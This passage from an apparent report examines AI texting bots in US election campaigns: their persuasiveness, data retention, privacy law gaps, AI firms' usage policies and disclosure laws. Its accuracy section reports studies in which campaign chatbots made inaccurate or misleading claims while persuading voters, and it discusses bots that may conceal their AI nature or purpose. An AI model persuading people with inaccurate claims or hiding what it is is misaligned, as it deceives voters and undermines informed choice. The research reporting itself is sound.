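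Hackenburg and colleagues' study of expert persuaders measured donations too. After talking with an AI or a professional canvasser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised about 15 pence more per person than the canvassers did. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Giving away part of a bonus or signing an online petition takes much less effort than voting.

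### Accuracy

An AI can tailor its answer to a voter's concern and still mislead her. In one conversation published by Lin and colleagues, the pro-Harris AI told someone interested in local climate projects that a $20 billion investment in them addressed their concern. An AI fact-checker scored the passage 44 out of 100, partly on the grounds that the investment wasn't one of Harris's current campaign policies. The pro-Trump AI made more inaccurate statements overall. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warned that such models can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

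Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that the methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to use facts and evidence, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. In the *Science News* article "Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters", David Rand, who worked on both the Lin and Hackenburg studies, said, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". Accuracy probably falls because a model that has to keep producing claims runs out of accurate ones.

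In the study of expert persuaders, people were poor at noticing false claims. The share of claims that were false barely correlated with whether people thought their partner had made things up (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders.

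Restricting a bot to approved documents should reduce false claims, but it may also make the bot less persuasive because it has fewer facts to use. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, telling the AI to avoid facts reduced its persuasive effect by more than half in Canada and by more than three-quarters in Poland. The tradeoff seems to vary by model. Chen and colleagues found that telling models to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models less persuasive, so a campaign could sometimes ask its bot to make fewer claims without losing votes.

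## Who can obtain the conversations and what protects them

Denise's conversation with the Pruitt bot was five texts long. The only sender details she saw were a phone number and a candidate's name. By the end of the conversation, her phone company, a messaging service, a texting firm, the supplier of the language model and the campaign could all have had a copy of some or all of it. The campaign could then pass its copy to consultants, its party and allied groups.

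### Where the copies are

Carriers can read the ordinary text messages they deliver, and so can the messaging service that connects the texting firm to the carriers. These messages don't have end-to-end encryption, which would hide them from everyone except the sender and the recipient. Carriers have usually kept the content of texts briefly or not at all, but they keep records of which numbers texted each other for much longer. Messaging services often keep the content because their customers want to look up old messages.

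The texting firm has the fullest copy. Tom Carroll told Deseret News that anyone Convos texts can reply at any time until the campaign ends, so the firm has a practical reason to keep conversations at least that long. Subtext's announcement of IONCandidate doesn't state whether Subtext or aKillion holds the transcripts, who owns them or when they are deleted.

Similar companies' policies give some idea of what to expect. Akashic's *Privacy Policy*, which covers an AI platform for campaigns, lists voter files, donation histories and engagement data among the things clients import or create there. Textellent, an ordinary business texting firm, says in its *Privacy Policy* that it is a "data processor" for information it handles on behalf of customers. A processor follows the instructions of its client, the controller, who decides what happens to the data. If the bot firms work this way, Denise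 would have to ask the campaign to delete her conversation. Higher Ground Labs' *Selecting the right generative AI tools in political tech* advises campaigns to look for vendors with transparent data policies, especially on ownership, which suggests that not every vendor has them.

Denise's messages also go to the company that runs the language model, unless the texting firm runs it itself. As of 2025, OpenAI kept most developers' traffic for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and didn't train its models on it unless the developer agreed. A texting firm can leave the voter's name out of what it sends, as David Kloiber did when his app wrote letters to Kentucky voters. Defending Digital Campaigns' *Sample AI Use Policy*, a template for campaign staff, forbids putting names, addresses or phone numbers into outside AI tools.

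But a bot can't leave out what the voter types. If Denise names her mother's care home, the model supplier gets the name. The *AI Services Terms and Conditions* of Wyng, a marketing platform, forbid clients to enter any data that reveals political opinions. A campaign bot could hardly work under that rule, because it asks voters for their opinions.

The campaign's own copy may be accessible to the most people, including staff, volunteers and consultants. Subtext markets IONCandidate to agencies as a way to manage "complex voter files" with less labor. An agency with several clients may hold several candidates' files.

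Campaigns also share voter data with their parties. In December 2015, a software error in VAN, the Democrats' shared database, briefly let staff on Bernie Sanders's presidential campaign search Hillary Clinton's data. The Democratic National Committee temporarily cut off the Sanders campaign's access to the voter file. Campaigns and outside groups can also trade voter data through an exchange on each side, the Data Trust for Republicans and the Democratic Data Exchange for Democrats, despite the limits on coordinating their spending. It is not known whether any bot conversations have gone through either exchange. In Wisconsin the outside group was the client, so it could have kept data on thousands of voters that Chris Taylor's campaign never saw.

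### Leaks

In June 2017, a researcher at the security firm UpGuard found files on about 198 million American voters on a server that anyone could open without a password. Deep Root Analytics, a data firm working for the Republican National Committee, had left them exposed for about 12 days. The files contained names and addresses, as well as predictions of people's religion and views on subjects such as gun control and abortion.

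TrueDialog, which carries texts for businesses and colleges, is a closer parallel to a bot firm. In 2019, vpnMentor researchers found one of its databases online, also without a password. The database held tens of millions of text messages, including replies from the people TrueDialog's customers had texted.

A leak from a texting bot would probably affect far fewer people than the Deep Root leak, since only about 10,000 voters answered the Wisconsin bot. But it could embarrass each of them more, because voters would find it harder to disown texts they wrote themselves than to dismiss a data firm's predictions about them.

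When the AI caller Ashley appeared before the 2024 elections, experts warned that its direct contact with voters could threaten data security, according to Swenson in *Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment*. Javaid's article on the 2026 texting firms doesn't mention a leak or misuse of data at any of them. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because Javaid wasn't investigating security and companies can take months to notice a leak.

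### After the election

After an election, old conversations are of little use to the campaign but still useful to others. Federal election rules let a campaign sell or rent its supporter list at a fair market price. When Wisconsin Governor Scott Walker left the presidential race in 2015, his campaign was about $1 million in debt, and it raised some of the money to repay it by renting out its email list. A list of voters who have complained about property taxes could be worth more per name to the next candidate than a plain list of addresses.

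A large market in voter data already exists. Aristotle (2026), a political data firm, says it gets personal details from sources including election offices, motor vehicle departments, consumer data resellers and social networks, and uses them for purposes such as voter outreach. Nobody has reported a sale of bot conversations, but a campaign that wanted to sell them could easily find buyers.

The texting firm may also want to reuse the conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues made AI more persuasive by training a second model on tens of thousands of earlier conversations. A firm that kept every client's transcripts could try the same thing, and Denise's replies to Pruitt's bot might then help another candidate. Whether the firm may do this depends on its contracts with campaigns, and none of the three firms has published one.

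### Courts and investigators

In February 2022, the House committee investigating the January 6 attack on the Capitol subpoenaed Salesforce, the Republican National Committee's email vendor. It wanted data on how the party's fundraising emails about the 2020 election had performed, and said it wasn't seeking information about individual recipients. The party sued, arguing that the subpoena would expose its digital strategy. A judge sided with the House committee in May, but the committee withdrew the subpoena in September while the party was appealing. A party can afford to fight a subpoena in court, but a voter might never learn that an investigator had asked a vendor for their texts.

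A lawsuit can also force a company to keep data it had promised to delete. In May 2025, the judge handling The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have erased. The order also covered developers' traffic, except for customers whose agreements barred OpenAI from storing any data. OpenAI had to keep saving new data until late September. The court later required OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A texting firm that used OpenAI's models that summer could have deleted a voter's conversation from its own servers while OpenAI was legally required to keep its copy.

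A subpoena can't recover a transcript that no longer exists, but a campaign has to delete it before a lawsuit is expected, because destroying evidence after that can be illegal.

### When a texting firm fails

Convos is a young company, and even established texting firms change hands. Employees now own Hustle, an older texting platform, according to a headline in Campaigns & Elections' *Political Tech* section. A firm that depends on election-year business may also run short of money in other years.

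Stored conversations can be put up for sale when a company goes bankrupt, as happened with Character.AI, a service that let people chat with AI companions. The company announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that user data will go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

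Character.AI's users had told it far more than most voters would tell a campaign, and some were children. But they had signed up for the service, so they knew which company had their chats. Voters who text a campaign bot don't choose the firm behind it and may never learn its name. If the firm went bankrupt, the campaign might claim that it owns the conversations, and the court would have to look at the contract to decide whether the firm could sell them.

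Voters would probably have weaker legal protection, too. The US Bankruptcy Code restricts the sale of personal information if the company had told people it wouldn't transfer their data. This applies only to information that people gave the company to get a product or service for personal, family or household use. Denise didn't get a product from the texting firm, which was working for Pruitt, and the firm may never have shown her a privacy policy. Unless the contract forbade the sale, the buyer could be a data broker or even a group supporting Pruitt's opponent.

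### Why privacy laws mostly miss campaigns

About 20 states have general privacy acts that let people see, correct and delete the data that companies hold about them. These rights would help Denise, whose record lists her as a likely Pruitt supporter because the software misread a joke. But most of the acts don't apply to campaigns. California's covers for-profit businesses. Virginia amended its act in 2022 to exempt political organizations, and Texas exempts them too. Colorado has no general exemption for nonprofits. But its act applies to organizations that do business in the state or sell to its residents, and it isn't clear that a campaign does either.

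In an op-ed quoted by Santa Clara Law, privacy lawyer Lydia de la Torre called the result an "inefficient patchwork" that in most cases doesn't apply to candidates and campaigns. She wrote that parties and their consultants merge state voter lists with data from brokers and the census to score Americans on their beliefs.

State privacy acts could apply to the texting firms because they are businesses. But most of the duties fall on whoever decides how to use the data, and a firm that only follows a campaign's instructions can say that the campaign decides. That would be harder to argue if the firm sold the conversations or used them to improve its bot for other clients. Even then, the firm might be too small for the acts to cover. California's act applies to businesses that have revenue above about $26 million, buy, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 residents or households, or earn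 at least half their revenue from selling or sharing data. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a smaller company that breaks its privacy promises, but it has little to enforce if the company made none.

State privacy acts give extra protection to "sensitive" data, which usually includes race, religion, health, sexual orientation and immigration status, but generally not political opinions. California also includes "philosophical beliefs" and the contents of text messages, except those sent to the business itself. Denise's remark about the care home might come closer to being sensitive than anything she wrote about taxes, although it concerns her mother's health and doesn't mention a diagnosis.

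Separate state laws limit the use of official voter lists. California allows their use only for election, scholarly, journalistic, political and governmental purposes. In Utah, voters can make their registrations private, but parties, candidates and their contractors may still get the voter's name, address, party affiliation and voting history, according to Vottiv's *Privacy Policy*. These laws restrict what a campaign can do with information from the state, so they wouldn't normally cover what Denise texted, even if the campaign stores both in the same database row.

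### What replying STOP does

Federal law requires consent before anyone calls a cell phone with an "automatic telephone dialing system", and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) treats texts as calls. The Consumer Federation of America argued in its 2019 filing that the statute didn't support a reading narrow enough to exempt peer-to-peer texts, but the FCC ruled in 2020 that a platform isn't an autodialer if a person has to send each message. The following year, in *Facebook v. Duguid*, the Supreme Court limited the term to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. A campaign that texts chosen numbers from a voter file probably doesn't need consent under this law, even if AI writes every reply. Political texts are also exempt from the national Do Not Call Registry.

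For texts that require consent, FCC rules let people withdraw it in any reasonable way, including by replying "stop", "quit" or "unsubscribe". The sender must comply within ten business days. Under wireless industry guidelines, senders should honor opt-outs more broadly, and carriers can block those that don't.

None of these rules requires the sender to delete anything, and the sender has to keep the number to know not to text it again. Andrew Missey told Campaigns & Elections that Convos honors opt-outs, but that assurance also covers only future texts. If Denise replies STOP, the texts should end, but her record can still list her income, her mother and her supposed support for Pruitt. It may also gain a tag showing that she opted out. To get the rest deleted, she would have to ask the campaign, which in most states could refuse.

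### The European Union's rules

In Europe, by contrast, the General Data Protection Regulation treats political opinions as a special category of data that organizations may not use unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent. Another lets parties and other nonprofit political bodies handle data about their members and people in regular contact with them, provided they don't disclose it to outsiders without consent. If Denise lived in the EU, she could also ask to see her record and have mistakes corrected.

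A 2024 EU regulation on political advertising, most of which took effect in October 2025, goes further for online ads. Sponsors may target people only with personal data that those people provided themselves and explicitly agreed to have used for political advertising. Even with consent, sponsors can't profile people using special categories of data, such as political opinions. They therefore couldn't profile a voter using a tag that records which candidate the voter leans toward, though it is less clear whether an ordinary text message counts as an online ad.

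### What the AI companies allow

Few US laws restrict campaign bots, so some of the most specific limits are the AI companies' own rules. The strictest, OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, ban campaign texts written or sent at scale, campaign chatbots that talk to the public, and the use of OpenAI's services to decide which voter should get which message. A message targeted at a segment of voters breaks the rules even if a person reviews it before it is sent. Campaigns may still use the tools to analyze data and summarize polls or surveys for internal use, so a staff member could probably ask ChatGPT which concerns came up most in a batch of replies. OpenAI also restricts profiling people or inferring sensitive traits, which makes tagging individual voters riskier than counting the topics in their replies.

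OpenAI kept the ban on scaled campaign messages for the midterms, according to an October 20 update to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Its terms matter more than they used to because, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune, OpenAI planned to stop testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people and to rely on its terms and monitoring instead.

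Anthropic, by contrast, has loosened its rules on campaign use. It once prohibited all campaign content, but its *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting. From September 2025, customers could not use Claude for personalized campaign targeting based on people's profiles. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced another revision, which took effect on November 12, nine days after the election. Campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on personalized vote targeting, as Rijo noted in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026).

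The current version, Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, still forbids mass messages to voters that hide their artificial origin, and it requires chatbots that talk to the public to disclose that they are AI. It also forbids systems that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Read literally, that rule would forbid giving Denise a sentiment score, though it is unclear whether Anthropic would apply it to the tone of a text. Summaries are less likely to violate the policy, because its surveillance section exempts aggregated or anonymized analysis.

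Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits tracking people without their consent, using personal data without legally required consent, and deceiving people about democratic processes, but it doesn't specifically ban campaigning. A Democratic National Committee official told Axios that committee staff may use Gemini because it fits well with the committee's existing tools. Meta's policy for its downloadable Llama models bars deception, and it bars collecting or inferring sensitive information about people without a legal right to it. It doesn't single out campaigns either.

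| Company | A bot that texts voters for a candidate | Choosing messages from voters' profiles | Summarizing replies for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Anthropic, through the election | No blanket ban; deception banned | Banned | No specific ban |
| Anthropic, from November 12 | Allowed if it discloses that it is AI | No blanket ban | Allowed |
| Google | No specific ban | No specific ban | No specific ban |
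| Meta (Llama) | No specific ban | No specific ban | No specific ban |

The models that Convos, Vector Political and aKillion use aren't publicly known. Javaid describes aKillion as a platform that lets people run their own large language models, which could mean models downloaded to its own servers. OpenAI's list of banned uses matches the bot firms' products almost item for item, so a firm that relied on OpenAI during the midterms was very likely breaking its rules. A firm that used Claude to answer voters' questions openly could have complied with Anthropic's rules, but not if it used Claude to choose later messages based on what each voter had written.

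Enforcement is also hard to judge from outside. OpenAI says it may restrict or close accounts. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* support page describes a mix of automated systems and human review, and Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes automated classifiers and a team of investigators. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations from one week, which would be about five conversations. But the figures come from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app, while a texting firm would normally connect its software to the model through the developer interface. And once someone has downloaded a Llama model, Meta can't see what they do with it.

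### Whether the limits should be tighter

The main legal argument against stricter rules is freedom of speech. American courts protect political speech more strongly than almost any other kind. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down, on free speech grounds, a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using pharmacy records to tailor their sales pitches to doctors. A law against using voters' replies to tailor campaign messages would invite the same challenge.

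A rule that applies to everyone has a better chance of surviving in court. The American Association of Political Consultants asked the Supreme Court to strike down the ban on automated calls to cell phones because it covered political calls. In 2020 the court removed an exception for people collecting government debts but left the ban in place. Ending campaigns' exemptions from ordinary privacy laws would therefore probably be safer than writing a special law for political texts, though campaigns would certainly challenge that too.

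There are also practical objections to privacy laws and bans. Louis DeSipio, an expert in electoral politics at the University of California, Irvine, told Schallhorn that AI could help people considering a run for school board or city council understand their district early on. Such candidates rarely have consultants, and a complicated privacy law would be harder on them than on a Senate campaign with lawyers. Broad bans also block harmless uses. Anthropic dropped its original ban partly because users said it interfered with policy research, civic education and political writing. Google and Meta responded to the EU's 2024 regulation by ending political advertising there, which hurts new parties that relied on cheap online ads.

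AI companies' policies may have limited effect on their own, because texting firms refused by the strictest companies can switch to a more permissive supplier or to a downloaded model that nobody monitors. Companies can also change their policies at any time, and voters have no say in them. OpenAI presents its own ban as a temporary measure to give the public and governments more time to adapt.

The main argument for legal limits is that voters have little control over their data. Even if Denise replies STOP, she can't find out which companies have her texts, correct the false tag or prevent a sale. Candidates would lose little persuasive power if they had to delete transcripts soon after election day, because in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, knowing about people beforehand added less than half a point to the effect of a conversation. A deletion rule could let campaigns keep opt-out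 numbers and anonymous totals. It wouldn't restrict what candidates say or whom they say it to, so it should be easier to defend in court than a ban on tailoring.

Campaigns would object most to losing the record of who supports them. Parties keep this record from one election to the next and use it to decide whom to remind to vote. Lawmakers could let campaigns keep each voter's answer about whom they support and still require them to delete the rest, including what Denise wrote about her mother. Denise would also need a right to correct the answer on her record, which is wrong.

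## What voters are told and how they judge it

Before Denise replied to the Pruitt bot, the campaign could have told her that she was texting with software, that the software was meant to win her vote, and that the campaign would keep her answers and use them to choose later messages. A campaign can give any one of these notices without the others. Reporters and lawmakers have mostly focused on whether voters know they are talking to a bot.

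The message to Wisconsin voters that Wisconsin Public Radio quoted identified its sender as a virtual assistant. It was less clear about its purpose, which was to win votes for Chris Taylor. Its offer to discuss Taylor's record "and why it matters" hints at support for Taylor, but a hurried reader could mistake it for a neutral voter guide. Joe Bachman of Defend Our Courts, the group using the bot, also described it as a way to give people information and "to educate them". The quoted part of the message doesn't mention that anyone would keep the replies.

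Other voters may not learn that they are texting a bot. Andrew Missey told Campaigns & Elections that Convos encourages campaigns to disclose the AI in the starter text, which leaves the decision to each campaign. He said the company was "not trying to deceive people" and that campaigns need a standard for using AI ethically and transparently. No public example of a campaign bot's texts appears to include a notice to voters that their replies are recorded.

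A notice about the bot also doesn't identify who runs it. Stefanie Party, the Cleveland voter tired of campaign texts, told Javaid that even when an AI claims to give her good information, "I really have no idea who's on the other side of that."

### What state laws require

State laws don't support most of what Javaid reported about disclosure. Javaid wrote that campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, and that New Jersey may soon require disclosure too.

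The North Dakota Legislative Assembly passed *House Bill No. 1167* (2025) with no votes against it. The law requires a disclaimer on political content that uses AI to "visually or audibly impersonate a human", such as a fake video or a cloned voice. But it doesn't apply to content that uses AI only to generate text, so nearly everything a texting bot sends is exempt. A campaign would need the disclaimer if it texted voters an AI-generated video of the candidate speaking. The law has no rule about first messages.

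A second North Dakota law does cover text messages, according to KVRR's *Gov. Armstrong signs 2 bills affecting North Dakota political communications, advertising*. On the day of the state's 2024 primary, voters received anonymous texts with the false claim that congressional candidate Julie Fedorchak had dropped out. The law makes it a crime to publish an untrue or misleading political ad knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. A campaign that sends truthful texts but hides its use of a bot wouldn't normally break this law.

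California's bot law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, is also narrower than Javaid describes. It bans using a bot online to influence a vote if the user intends to mislead people about its artificial identity and to deceive them about the content. Disclosing the bot protects the user from liability, but the law doesn't require the disclosure to come in the first message. A campaign that never mentions its bot could argue that it didn't intend to deceive anyone.

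The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have required roughly what Javaid described. Bots would have had to identify themselves when they first communicated with someone and answer truthfully if asked whether they were human, with a penalty of $1,000 per violation. The Assembly passed the bill 77–2, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) lists Microsoft as a supporter and no known opponents. But another committee held the bill that August, and it did not become law. According to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), California legislators passed other chatbot measures in 2026, which were awaiting the governor's decision in early September.

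New Jersey already had the strictest of these rules. The New Jersey Legislature's *P.L. 2019, Chapter 486* (2020) requires anyone who uses an online bot to seek support for a candidate to disclose it "at the outset". Legislators removed a requirement to prove an intent to mislead, so a campaign can't defend itself by saying it didn't mean to mislead anyone. Fines start at $2,500 and rise to $10,000 for a third offense. The law took effect in July 2020, according to *New Jersey*, a guide by the law firm Orrick.

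It is uncertain whether the New Jersey and California bot laws cover text messages. Both define "online" as appearing on a public-facing website or application. A phone's messaging app is an application, but a private text doesn't appear in public the way a social media post does.

Both laws also define a bot as an account where "all or substantially all" of the activity doesn't come from a person. If a volunteer sends 100,000 starter texts, 1,000 people reply, and the software sends each of them three answers, the software has written only 3,000 of the 103,000 messages sent from that number. A campaign could argue that the number isn't a bot, although a court might look at each conversation separately.

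New Jersey's newer bill, A4729, would avoid these problems. It would cover chatbots that use generative AI to give voters information about elections or about a candidate's record, positions or qualifications, according to the National Law Review's *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026). The notice would have to come before the content, and fines would be $6,000 for a first offense and $12,000 after that. The bill's definition of a candidate lists state and local offices but not federal ones, so it may not fully cover bots working for congressional candidates. LegiList's *A 4729* (2026) lists the bill's latest action as its referral to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on May 11.

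| Measure | Status | Covers AI-written texts | Requires notice of the bot at the start | Requires notice that replies are kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota HB 1167 | Law | No, if AI only generates text | No | No |
| California bot law | Law | Unclear | No | No |
| California AB 410 | Held in committee in 2025 | Unclear | Yes | No |
| New Jersey bot law | Law since 2020 | Unclear | Yes | No |
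| New Jersey A4729 | Last known to be in committee | Yes | Yes, before the AI's content | No such rule in the National Law Review's summary |

So even a campaign that followed every rule in the table could build a record on Denise without telling her. Another New Jersey bill, A5607, would address the data more directly by restricting the use of chat logs for advertising, training and profiling, and generally limiting their storage to two years (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). The Consumer Federation of America, which had objected to peer-to-peer texting in 2019, helped write the model for the bill. Legislators introduced it on October 5, too late for the midterms, and it was still in committee in mid-November. The bill treats chatbots as consumer products, and it isn't clear that a campaign's texting bot would count as one.

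Legislators elsewhere are also proposing chatbot laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states and lists disclosure requirements separately from limits on collecting or sharing data. For example, a Michigan bill that has passed one chamber has data limits but no regular disclosure requirement.

No federal law appears to require any of the three notices for campaign texts. The Federal Communications Commission's 2024 ruling on AI-generated voices applies to calls. That year, the commission also proposed requiring anyone who asks for consent to AI-generated calls or texts to mention the AI in the request, but it doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. The Federal Election Commission declined in 2024 to write new rules for AI in campaign ads. It pointed instead to an existing ban on fraudulently claiming to speak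 for another candidate, which a bot wouldn't violate if the candidate it speaks for approved it.

### How people judge AI outreach

Campaigns have a reason to avoid disclosure if voters dislike what they learn. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested this with 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK. Each person named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then read a description of a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to get in touch. The descriptions varied at random in whether a human campaigner or an AI chatbot would make contact, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

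The participants rated the outreach on seven-point scales. The table gives the average effect of replacing the human with AI, and of replacing an informational aim with a persuasive one:

| Rating | AI, US | AI, UK | Persuasion, US | Persuasion, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | 0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.18 (not significant) | −0.23 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
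| Positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Threat to freedom of opinion | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| Negative view of the sponsor | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |

In the US, AI made the outreach about half a point less acceptable and worsened views of the sponsor by a similar amount, but it didn't detectably change people's willingness to take part. The confidence interval for willingness ran from −0.17 to 0.21, so a large drop is unlikely. Willingness was low to begin with, averaging 3.58 out of 7, perhaps because few people want to discuss an issue they care about with the other side.

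Jungherr and Rauchfleisch conclude that a campaign could get the participation it wants while damaging its reputation. Bot firms report replies and conversations, which wouldn't reveal this damage. Most of the damage might come from the large majority who never reply, since they can still see that a campaign uses AI and think less of it.

In the UK, using AI lowered several ratings less when the outreach aimed to persuade than when it aimed to inform, probably because opinions of persuasive outreach were already low. The US results leaned the same way but could be due to chance. The researchers had expected AI to hurt ratings of persuasive outreach more. People objected to AI at least as much when the stated aim was only to inform, which is awkward for campaigns that present their bots as helpful sources of information.

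People who considered AI risky reacted more strongly against it. In the UK, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more willing to take part when the contact was an AI. The US result was similar but not statistically significant.

Participants reacted to a description they read for about 20 seconds, not to a real text or conversation. They all imagined hearing from a campaign that disagreed with them about something important. Supporters and undecided voters might mind less, and someone asking a bot where to vote might not mind at all. The study didn't test how people react to being told that a campaign will store their answers, so it can't show whether that would bother them more than the AI does.

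### When people prefer to hear from AI

Missey acknowledged that some voters are reluctant to text with an AI but said, anecdotally, that others talk for longer when told they are texting with one. His claim is compatible with the experiment, because if a label discourages some people and appeals to others, average willingness can stay the same while conversations get longer. But a firm sees the conversations of people who accepted the AI, while those who disliked it may just ignore the text.

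There is better evidence that an AI label can make people more receptive. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes four experiments in which Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek gave people arguments against their own position, such as a case against vaccination for someone who favored it. Everyone in an experiment read the same message, but the researchers told some that it came from a person and others that it came from AI.

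People were more open to opposing arguments when they thought AI had produced them. They were also more willing to share the arguments and look for more information, and showed less animosity toward the other side. One reason was that they assumed AI wasn't trying to persuade them. They also thought it was less biased and better informed than a person.

Those assumptions are wrong for a campaign bot, which works for one side and usually answers from that side's documents. A notice that discloses the AI but not its purpose could therefore make some voters less guarded than no notice would. The phrase "virtual assistant" is particularly reassuring because people associate it with software that sets timers and tracks packages. Telling voters that the bot is trying to win their vote would correct the mistake, but in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment, a persuasive aim had by far the largest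 effect on whether people felt their freedom of opinion was threatened. Campaigns therefore have more to gain from being vague about the bot's purpose than about the use of a bot.

### The dispute within the texting industry

Some of the strongest criticism of texting bots comes from people who run older texting services. Josh Justice of Peerly told Javaid, "I don't think it's ethical to use generative A.I. to communicate with voters". He thinks campaigns that use persuasive bots should say so immediately, and that a disclaimer would make the practice "a lot better". But he said it "defeats the purpose of what everybody started out doing", presumably meaning contact between people. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win thinks the risk of false or offensive answers outweighs the benefits.

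Republican strategist Eric Wilson expects AI to make campaigns "more interactive, more responsive and more personalized" and to let them do more with fewer resources. Tom Carroll calls Convos's product "the greatest volunteer you've ever had" because it answers quickly and in any language. A voter who speaks little English and wants to know how to register could get more help from it than from a volunteer who can't read her question.

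All four have something at stake. Bots could take business from Justice's and Rifkin's companies, Carroll sells bots, and Wilson's organization promotes new campaign technology. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns has less reason to favor one kind of texting over another. She thinks generative AI might help texts raise turnout, but that campaigns would do better using it to find new ways to reach people. A more honest label won't make texts welcome if voters are already tired of them.

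The people in this dispute argue mostly about who or what writes the messages, and much less about the records. Justice considers AI acceptable for analyzing data and guiding volunteers. A campaign that followed his advice could have a volunteer text Denise, then run her replies through the same tagging software the bot firms use. She would have talked to a person, but the campaign would still have a record listing her as a Pruitt supporter. A law that applies only to bots wouldn't require the campaign to tell her anything.

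### What informed consent would require

Campaigners could argue that Denise consented by replying. She knew she was writing to a campaign and could have ignored the text. Canvassers also note people's answers without first reading them a privacy notice. She might well expect the campaign to read her reply, and even to text her about taxes again.

But her reply is weak evidence that she agreed to anything more. She asked about property taxes, and had no reason to expect that software would estimate her income from a remark about her mother, or that a later campaign would buy the estimate. For her consent to be informed, she would need to know what the campaign keeps, what it infers, who else can get the data and how long they will have it. She would also need to be able to refuse and still get an answer about taxes.

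Space is not much of an excuse for leaving out the basic facts. A standard text message holds 160 characters, and this invented example uses 156:

"This is an AI texting to win your vote for Alan Pruitt. We save your replies and use them to choose later texts. You can ask about his plans or reply STOP to opt out."

It gives all three notices but doesn't explain the inferences or who else receives the data. A link could provide those details, but few people would open it. A better bot would answer Denise's question first, then ask whether the campaign may save her concern and text her about it again. Unless she said yes, the campaign would keep only what it needed to finish the conversation and honor an opt-out. Campaigns would have fewer records, but they would come from people who wanted to hear more.

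Voters also have to be able to withdraw consent. Replying STOP only ends the texts, so a campaign that takes consent seriously would need a second command, such as DELETE, that erases the conversation and everything the software inferred from it. The campaign would also have to pass the request to the texting firm and anyone else with a copy.

Even a good notice wouldn't solve some of these problems. Denise can't object to a tag she can't see, and her mother had no chance to refuse. People can also know that an AI is meant to persuade them and still change their minds, as participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments did. Disclosure gives voters a reason to be careful about what they write, but protecting them afterward requires limits on what campaigns may keep and share.

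Campaigns may worry that mentioning the records would drive voters away. They could test this by adding a notice about the records to some starter texts at random. With about 150,000 people in each group, a campaign would have a good chance of detecting a drop in the reply rate from 1% to 0.9%. Defend Our Courts texted more than seven times that many people in Wisconsin, so an organization of its size could run the test in a single election. It should also survey some of the people who didn't reply, because the notice could affect what they think of the candidate without changing the reply rate.
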